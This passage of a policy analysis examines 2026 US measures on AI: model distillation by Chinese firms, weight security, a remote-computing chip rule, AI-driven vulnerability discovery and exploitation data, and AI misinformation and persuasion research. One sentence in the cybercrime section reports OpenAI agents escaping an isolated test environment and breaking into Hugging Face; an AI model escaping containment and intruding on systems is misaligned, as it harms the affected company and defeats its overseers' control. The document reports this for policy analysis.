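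US officials had been raising the issue for months before the advisory. In April 2025 the House select committee on China, whose members include some of Beijing's strongest critics in Congress, concluded that DeepSeek had very probably copied American models. In April 2026 the State Department told diplomats around the world to raise distillation with their host governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). That July, Commerce officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned them that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft.

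The Chinese officials in Chengdu defended distillation as standard AI development and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. In public, China has accused Washington of seeking AI "hegemonism" and argued that American companies do the same thing. Its embassy said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*. The comparison with American companies is fair for the technique itself, but it doesn't answer the charge about false identities and stolen cards.

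The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know the Chinese companies' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published a measurement that would settle this. Anthropic's counts show how hard the companies tried to copy Claude, but not how much their models improved as a result. The Shanghai project began with a capable Chinese model and added fewer than 11,000 examples, so distillation cannot explain the abilities the model already had. Reuters also noted that the technique cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, or remove the need for advanced chips. On this evidence, distillation has probably saved Chinese companies time and money,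 but nobody has proved that it is the main reason for their progress.

The agencies recommended that American developers look for suspicious patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum, and share what they find with cloud companies and one another. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the copied data is worth less. A developer that mistakes an honest customer for a copier would then give worse answers to someone who has no way of knowing. None of these measures involves checking every user's nationality.

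### Stealing the weights

The theft of a model's weights would be the most serious of the three dangers, because the thief would get all of the model's capabilities and the developer could no longer control its use. Distillation copies only some of those capabilities. Officials have published less evidence of weight theft than of the other two dangers. The September advisory is about copying models' answers. BIS argued in the Diffusion Rule that weights would be easy to divert, but it did not report that any had been stolen.

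President Trump addressed the security of American AI in a memorandum to the defence and intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026, a week before the order to Anthropic. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. It lists distillation as one of the threats, but does not mention weights by name or describe any theft.

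Much of the help it proposes would make theft harder. Agencies could warn AI companies about hostile groups, vet the companies' staff, test their defences in joint exercises and strengthen the physical and digital security of data centres. They could also do security research that companies can't do alone, and give them the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. Vetting matters because an employee with legitimate access to a model's weights might be able to steal them without breaking in.

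The help is only for "willing" developers, so a developer can decline it. The memorandum also orders the agencies to agree on baseline security practices for AI, but these are for the government's own defence and intelligence bodies and would not bind the companies that hold the weights. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report how they protected their weights, but since its repeal, federal officials have depended mainly on what companies choose to tell them.

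NSPM-11 also calls for national security staff to get the most advanced models "without delay" and tells agencies to set up exchanges for sharing models across secure networks. This can make models harder to protect, because every additional copy of a model's weights has to be guarded. The Congressional Research Service saw a similar problem in Executive Order 14409, under which developers volunteer new models for government review. If federal systems hold sensitive details about many companies' models, those systems become an attractive target.

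The memorandum also directs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI, and the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. Better intelligence might eventually show whether any state has stolen an American model. For now, the public case for worrying about theft rests on how valuable the weights are and how hard it would be to recover them. This is a good reason to guard the weights closely, but a poor argument for restricting who may send prompts to a hosted model, because that restriction doesn't make the weights any harder to steal.

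### The November 2026 chip rule

The newest federal measure against China is the chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which requires a licence to supply data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, which it described in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as "written by and at the direction of" the National Security Council and the Treasury. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted that the rule came amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions that Congress would closely examine the administration's approach.

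A supplier needs the licence only if it knows that a data centre will serve such customers. Whether a customer counts depends on where its group has its headquarters, so the requirement covers a data centre in Malaysia that serves the Singapore subsidiary of a group headquartered in China.

BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units on its scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading type when the Diffusion Rule came out. That is less than half of what a single buyer could have obtained without a licence under that rule. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked to work as one. They also need a licence to rent chips to a Chinese customer above the limit, even if they first bought the chips for another purpose. Data centres that already serve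 such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

The rule does not restrict the use of American models. BIS did not explain this in its announcement, but its stated aim was to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions on shipping chips. There was no comparable standing restriction on using a hosted model, which may be why the rule does not cover it. The rule also removed the export-control entry for model weights that the Diffusion Rule had created.

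A Chinese company that rents a thousand chips can train any model it likes on them, and the owner of the data centre may never know what it is building. If the company uses Claude instead, Anthropic can read its prompts, refuse them or close the account. That is some reason for the government to concentrate on restricting access to chips and leave developers to police the use of their hosted models.

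The two problems are connected, however, because distillation lets a company get more out of the chips it has. A Chinese laboratory that can no longer rent computing power abroad therefore has a stronger reason to collect answers from American models. The chip rule does not cover the resellers who supply those answers.

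## What do officials fear from cybercriminals?

Officials worry that the most capable models could let an ordinary gang break into banks, hospitals and power companies, which used to take skills that few people have. Criminals can use an American model through their own account or somebody else's, without advanced chips or a data centre. State hackers could use the models in the same way, but the concern here is theft and extortion. Anthropic thinks cybercrime may already cost the world around $500 billion a year, though it says the total is hard to estimate.

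This fear changed federal policy in the spring of 2026. Weeks after President Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Fifteen months into the term, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans to vet new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The options included a formal government review. Some officials wanted the government to have first access but no power to block a release, and Executive Order 14409 was closer to what they wanted.

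The immediate cause was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April and withheld from the public. Axios called it the first model to trigger panic. Two months before the White House briefings, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in effect blacklisting it. Now the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use the company's new models anyway. Developers cooperated, partly because they hoped to avoid harsher rules.

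### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A software vulnerability is a flaw that can let an outsider read data, crash a machine or take it over. The most prized are zero-days, which the program's makers don't yet know about. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

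Anthropic described three cases. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The third was a group of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Together, they let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

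The people who maintain the programs had already repaired all three. Outsiders could not check most of the other findings. Anthropic explained in a technical post that more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. For many of the flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later whether the company has changed its account.

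Anthropic gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It named this programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

On 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of the organisations work in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to the paper, the model was still not on general sale because neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. By the time the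 Commerce Department's order arrived on 12 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards.

### How OpenAI's Daybreak compares

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has the same purpose but is easier to enter. OpenAI argued in *Daybreak* (2026) that such tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Individuals as well as organisations can apply. Security firms can build OpenAI's models into their products, so small businesses benefit without direct access to them.

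Since August Daybreak has had two tiers. Blue, meant for most defenders, offers general models without the outer checks that screen security requests. Red offers models specially trained for security research. On OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95 per cent. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its ordinary safeguards. Under Blue it completed only 2 per cent, because the model itself still refuses such requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions as identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and a legal declaration. Individual users have also needed a physical security key since September.

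The two companies' programmes have grown more alike. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of its own, which security professionals can apply for, and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them. Both companies now sort users by the work they do and the checks they pass, and neither has described nationality as the test.

### The argument for giving defenders a head start

Supporters of early access argue that defenders should get the best models first, because AI models find flaws faster than people do, and an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix many. They also assume, though they don't always say so, that defenders can repair the flaws they find before attackers get an equally good model.

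Many people in government accept some version of this. The White House's cyber office, under the National Cyber Director, was working on security tests for AI models before the June order. The order gave CISA 30 days to start helping organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. It also assigned work to the Treasury, which includes the supervisor of national banks, and to the Justice Department, which includes the FBI.

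US allies share this concern. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned company boards that cyber risk "can no longer be treated as a purely technical issue", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*. The think tank IAPS went further in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, urging policymakers to treat Mythos, and the general rise in such abilities, as a national security risk that required urgent action.

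### Do models find flaws faster than people?

Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, and later added simulated attacks with many steps. In a summary carried in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute calls Claude Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models". This is useful confirmation because the institute is a government body that doesn't sell the model, but it compares Mythos only with older models, not with human experts. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, worked with OpenAI on tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before their release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its June announcement but didn't give CAISI's results.

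The best models solved under 20 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But models taking the test have to reproduce known flaws, which is easier to score than a search for new ones and may also be easier to do. The test also doesn't distinguish restricted models from ordinary ones very well, since GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent and the general GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. The gap was wider on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The specialised model scored 39.5 per cent on it and the general one about 26.

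Firefox provides better evidence from real software. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview in the browser's April release, more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average. This is a product page, and Anthropic had an incentive to choose its best case. Still, Mozilla's programmers must have thought the flaws were worth fixing.

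The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had a worse experience. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 of them by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still awaiting a decision. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real.

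The two figures describe different sets of reports, however. Anthropic's rate covers 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, traces the curl reports to a newer scanning service, which leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic also calculates its rate generously, counting real bugs that others had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

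The model also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Counts of "high-severity" flaws based on the model's own ratings are therefore probably too high.

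All of this is compatible with the claim that AI has made the search much faster, and Garrity himself calls AI an effective tool for finding flaws. But his numbers are evidence against treating one company's withheld model as the main cause. By 9 November he had traced 442 of the year's publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the total. Many researchers and companies have been searching code with other AI tools, and Axios judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos before Trump signed the June order.

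### Are criminals using the new flaws?

The public catalogue of software flaws gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German AI news site. There were 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

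That percentage can be too reassuring, because if the number of flaws doubles and the exploited share stays the same, attackers are using twice as many. The growth so far seems smaller than that. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of those recorded in the period. The share a year earlier was 1.9 per cent. That would be roughly 460 flaws if about half of 2025's total appeared in the first six months, which would make the increase less than a tenth.

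Early attacks have not increased much either. VulnCheck (2026) counted about 200 flaws recorded in the first half of 2026 that came under attack within 31 days of publication, about the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that the company knew people had found with AI tools, and two of the 442 that it credits to Anthropic.

Google's threat researchers found a sharper rise. They counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. At that pace, the full-year total would be about two-thirds higher than 2025's. Google's count is much smaller than VulnCheck's and follows different rules, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but both rose.

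Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. In Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future put the average at 24 hours, down from 72 the year before. The two figures must measure different intervals, because sampling differences couldn't explain so large a gap.

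In VulnCheck's half-year data, about 23 per cent of exploited flaws showed signs of attack on or before the day they were published, down from about 29 per cent in 2025. That share ought to have risen if criminals were using AI to discover large numbers of secret flaws. Google's researchers also point to fast attacks against known flaws rather than a surge in zero-days. They raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to study published fixes and attack systems that have not yet installed them.

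In one case Google describes, a defender's AI research agent found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so within a week. Some of the intruders installed cryptocurrency-mining programs on victims' machines, which suggests that at least some of the attacks were for profit. Google did not establish that the attackers had used AI themselves.

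Anthropic's September report on misuse offers more direct evidence, since AI carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, running without their usual safeguards, had escaped an isolated test environment, which OpenAI had not intended, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Carrier Management.

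VulnCheck interprets the low exploitation figures as evidence that companies have exaggerated the danger. The figures are good evidence that AI-made attacks have not already overwhelmed defenders. They are weaker evidence of what would happen without limits, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and developers block many security requests on the models they do sell. Successful defence would also keep exploitation of reported flaws low, because somebody may repair a flaw that a defender reports before a criminal exploits it.

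### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

The repair figures give the strongest support for the idea that attackers have the easier job. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a mailing list for security specialists, recorded the dashboard's early totals in May. The table compares these with the totals that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

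| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share repaired | 6 per cent | 12 per cent |

The repaired share doubled, but the backlog tripled. Behind it were 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which no outside firm had reviewed.

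Garrity counted the entries in Anthropic's ledger, a separate list on the same site, and got a worse result. Only 217 were marked "fixed", while 4,866 others had gone to maintainers, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* for Infosecurity Magazine. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes. Garrity had noticed in September that the dashboard and the ledger showed different numbers of fixes, and he could not reconcile them. On either count, most of the reported flaws still had no known fix.

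KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source projects. It omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find with the model and quietly fix in their own products. The public numbers are therefore a fair measure of how volunteers are coping, but they understate Glasswing's overall benefit.

Volunteer maintainers lack time above all. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 per cent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year. Such a team can receive more reports from a model in a week than it can read. Anthropic also lacks the time to check its own findings. By October it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. To help maintainers, OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pays security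 researchers to check both the reports and the proposed repairs before maintainers receive them.

Models can write repairs as well, but not reliably. Researchers at the password company 1Password asked two frontier models to repair six complex, serious flaws under varied conditions. Their paper, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), reports few complete repairs. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. OpenAI reports much better results from its Codex Security tool. By June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the company's software had classed over 500,000 more as fixed. The 1Password flaws were deliberately hard, and OpenAI's larger figure relies on automatic classification, so models' reliability on everyday flaws may lie somewhere between the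 two results.

Rich organisations can hire people instead. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos found. A community bank can't hire on that scale. Hendrix and Faler also linked that month's outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and elsewhere to the rush to install repairs, although the outages may have had other causes.

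A repair protects only those who install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) observed in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a large part of the harm from hacking comes from flaws that are already public but not yet repaired on every machine. Publishing a repair also draws attackers' attention to the flaw. So even if a large software company uses its head start to make its product safer, a customer that is slow to install the repair, such as a small hospital, can be briefly worse off.

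How long a head start defenders need therefore depends more on repairing flaws than on finding them. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and GPT-5.5 suggests that one rival had one sooner. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in a few weeks, but the open-source projects still had thousands outstanding after seven months. The evidence supports giving defenders early access, especially with money and people for repairs. It gives much less support to keeping everyone else out for a long time, which would also leave many defenders without the model.

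### Punishing misuse instead

Executive Order 14409 contains another remedy, which does not restrict access to AI models. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage a computer without authorisation, or to commit a further crime during such a break-in. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text in the Federal Register, lists three existing federal laws, on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. The priority explicitly covers people who send an AI agent to take the data and then use that data for a crime.

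The section imposes no duties on developers or ordinary users. A security tester who has the owner's permission to attack a system commits no offence under it, however capable the model. This makes it more precise than an access limit, which requires judging people before they have done anything. It is also narrower than its heading, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", suggests. A fraudster who uses AI to write convincing emails but never breaks into a computer falls outside the new priority, although ordinary fraud law still applies.

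Prosecution usually comes too late to prevent the damage. It deters people who expect to be caught, so it is less likely to deter a gang in a country that won't extradite its members. Investigators also need evidence of who did what. The developer of a hosted model may still have a criminal's conversations with it, but if he runs an open-weight model on his own machine, no one else has such a record.

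## How much does misinformation count in the debate?

OpenAI held back a language model in 2019 for fear of misinformation, seven years before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for fear of hacking. Some members of Congress and election officials still raise concerns about misinformation, but the federal measures of 2026 barely address it.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose, though it usually needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible abuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, and mass-producing faked posts, spam and phishing messages. The company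 therefore published a much smaller version and withheld the full model. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped fewer would do so, and that the delay would give people time to discuss the risks. It then released GPT-2 in stages, by number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up the weights). The first public version had 117 million. In May OpenAI published one with 345 million and gave two larger ones to selected partners for study. A version with 774 million followed in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps gave the company time to weigh the risks and benefits of each size before publishing the next.

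The partners' results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the August version 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little danger. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

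That finding doesn't show that the original fear was foolish, or that the delay prevented harm. Nine months is a short time, GPT-2 was an unreliable writer, and OpenAI conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. The delay didn't keep the technology scarce. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI. By November other developers had published larger models.

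### What the 2026 measures leave out

The threshold for covered frontier models in Executive Order 14409 depends only on "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could write flawless propaganda but could not hack would fall below it. The order's text in the Federal Register never mentions misinformation, propaganda or elections. In its June letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department cited a different danger, use by foreign military intelligence.

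People use "misinformation" for several problems, some of which have nothing to do with access to AI models. A foreign government can run a covert campaign through fake accounts. An American candidate can publish a deepfake (a realistic fabricated video or recording) of an opponent. A chatbot can give a voter the wrong deadline without anyone intending to deceive her. In August 2024, five state election chiefs complained to Elon Musk that Grok, his company's chatbot, had done this after Joe Biden left the presidential race.

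Restricting access does not help when a model's errors mislead its own user. That user needs a more accurate model or a link to the election office, and withholding the newest model might leave them with a worse one. In a covert campaign or a deepfake, the user means to deceive other people, so it makes sense to ask whether that user should have access.

### Foreign influence campaigns

Developers can often see a campaign while its organisers are still preparing it. Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report and rated their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider public exposure. The table shows five of the cases.

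| Who ran it | What they used Claude for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking operator working through a radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts, staff contracts | Four |
| People working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, invented personas, messages in several languages | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh supporting the ousted Awami League | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
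| A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites, at least 8,913 in all | Two |
| A Turkish technology company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Software to target voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |

Most of the material attracted little or no genuine attention. State media broadcasts reached the most people, as in the Central African case, where the station already had listeners. The low ratings may slightly understate the material's reach, because Anthropic closed some accounts before the operators could build an audience and relies on outside research to learn what happens to text after it leaves Claude. None of the nine operations used Fable or Mythos.

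OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar pattern. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The wider effort had at least hundreds of staff and used Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own machines. The campaign against Takaichi seems to have achieved little. The most popular of its YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views.

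The same report describes how a Russian network called Rybar published batches of posts written with ChatGPT. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

Two other OpenAI reports concern the United States more directly. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills, along with a second group that attacked US tariffs. OpenAI put this activity in Category One. The company depends on data centres, so it has an interest in linking their critics to Beijing, though it acknowledged that the public debate was legitimate. In August it exposed a Russian operation promoting a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute.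 *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising them.

US intelligence officials have said less in public about 2026. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) quotes people familiar with US intelligence and independent researchers who said all three countries were using AI in disinformation before the midterms. Russia was the most aggressive online. But it was unclear whether any of them was yet using AI to plan large campaigns against the midterms, as they had elsewhere. Officials also worried that foreign states would plant material online for chatbots to repeat, which a state can do without access to the chatbot's model.

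### AI-made advertising in the midterms

American campaigns used AI much more openly. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026). The multiple is so large partly because they spent so little in 2024, at most about $62,000 by that ratio. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the ads.

Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI by mid-October. Rogelberg (2026) found in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 per cent of the videos did not disclose their use of AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing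 labels to a patchwork of state laws.

An ad made with AI isn't necessarily a deepfake, and the project's count includes ads that AI tools generated only in part. The totals therefore don't show how much of the money was spent on deception. They also don't measure how many voters changed their minds.

The October figures suggest that access limits would have little effect on this kind of advertising. They work out at more than $600,000 of promotion per ad, and a campaign spending that much can afford to make the ad some other way. A rule that limits access by nationality wouldn't affect an American campaign. A disclosure law at least applies to the ad itself, whichever tool the campaign used.

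### How persuasive are the models?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions 9.4 points further than in the control group.

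Conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. Training methods could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently after the first stage, differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

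The most effective instruction was to give the participant plenty of facts and evidence, but it also made the claims less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o followed it, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, however. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

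These effects are large for political persuasion, but the participants were paid and had agreed to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot. The influence operations that Anthropic and OpenAI found mostly produced posts and articles, which the experiments suggest are less persuasive than conversation.

### The officials who worry and the censorship objection

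Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, have pressed the concern hardest this year. In October they described Russian disinformation aimed at Democrats and supporters of Ukraine, and more targeted Chinese efforts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). Warner, whose concern extends beyond fake posts, told Drozdiak that AI tools help foreign states plan operations and "figure out how to make their interference more effective". The Malaysian case supports his argument, since its operators used Claude to build the software that ran their fake accounts and to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

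Before the 2024 election, US intelligence agencies regularly briefed the public on foreign interference, including the use of AI. Cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners has since weakened, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* describes how the Trump administration scaled back its work against foreign disinformation, even though the president warned in a July address that foreign states could attack US election systems.

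The administration justified the retreat as a defense of free speech. In Executive Order 14149, signed on his first day back in office, Trump accused the Biden administration of using the fight against misinformation to suppress lawful speech. The administration's AI Action Plan later called for the Commerce Department's standards institute to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

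Critics of misinformation policy argue that somebody has to decide what is false, and that an official who does so can be wrong or favour his own party. They point to Facebook, which banned claims that people had made the covid virus, then lifted the ban in May 2021, when the question was plainly still open. Rules against misinformation can also restrict satire. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. If a government could withhold a general-purpose model because people might use it to say false things, it could also restrict everything else they might write with it.

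This is a strong argument against using truth as the test for access, but a weaker one against measures aimed at foreign operators who hide who they are. The Chinese accounts that complained about electricity prices linked to genuine news reports, and many Americans hold the same view. The campaign was deceptive because its operators posed as Americans, and OpenAI could close the accounts without deciding whether data centres raise prices.

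### Would limits on the newest models help?

Many propagandists don't need the newest models. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT, and none of Anthropic's nine cases involved its most capable models. The people behind several of these campaigns also got around location rules by using VPNs, which disguise where a user is.

The persuasion experiments support the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A second model picked the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

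But the second model, which chose the small model's replies, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's API on 56,283 conversations with real people. A propagandist copying the method in 2025 would have needed a hosted American model and a lot of data on how people respond. Open models have improved since, and one could probably choose the replies now, though the data would still be expensive to collect.

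The objection may also fail if the most advanced models become much more persuasive. The experiments ended in May 2025 and used models that are now old, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has since beaten skilled human persuaders in written conversation. A model that could also find receptive people and keep thousands of them talking for weeks could have more influence than one that writes posts few people read. No published case so far shows a model being used this way.

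Restricting access can also make misinformation campaigns harder to detect. People who run these campaigns with a hosted model reveal their plans to its developer, which is how OpenAI learned of the campaign against Takaichi and traced the posts advertising the fake think tank. If they switch to models on their own machines, the developer can't see what they are doing.

A government that wanted to restrict models for their persuasive power would first need a way to measure that power. A single test before release might not be enough, because the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o came from later training.

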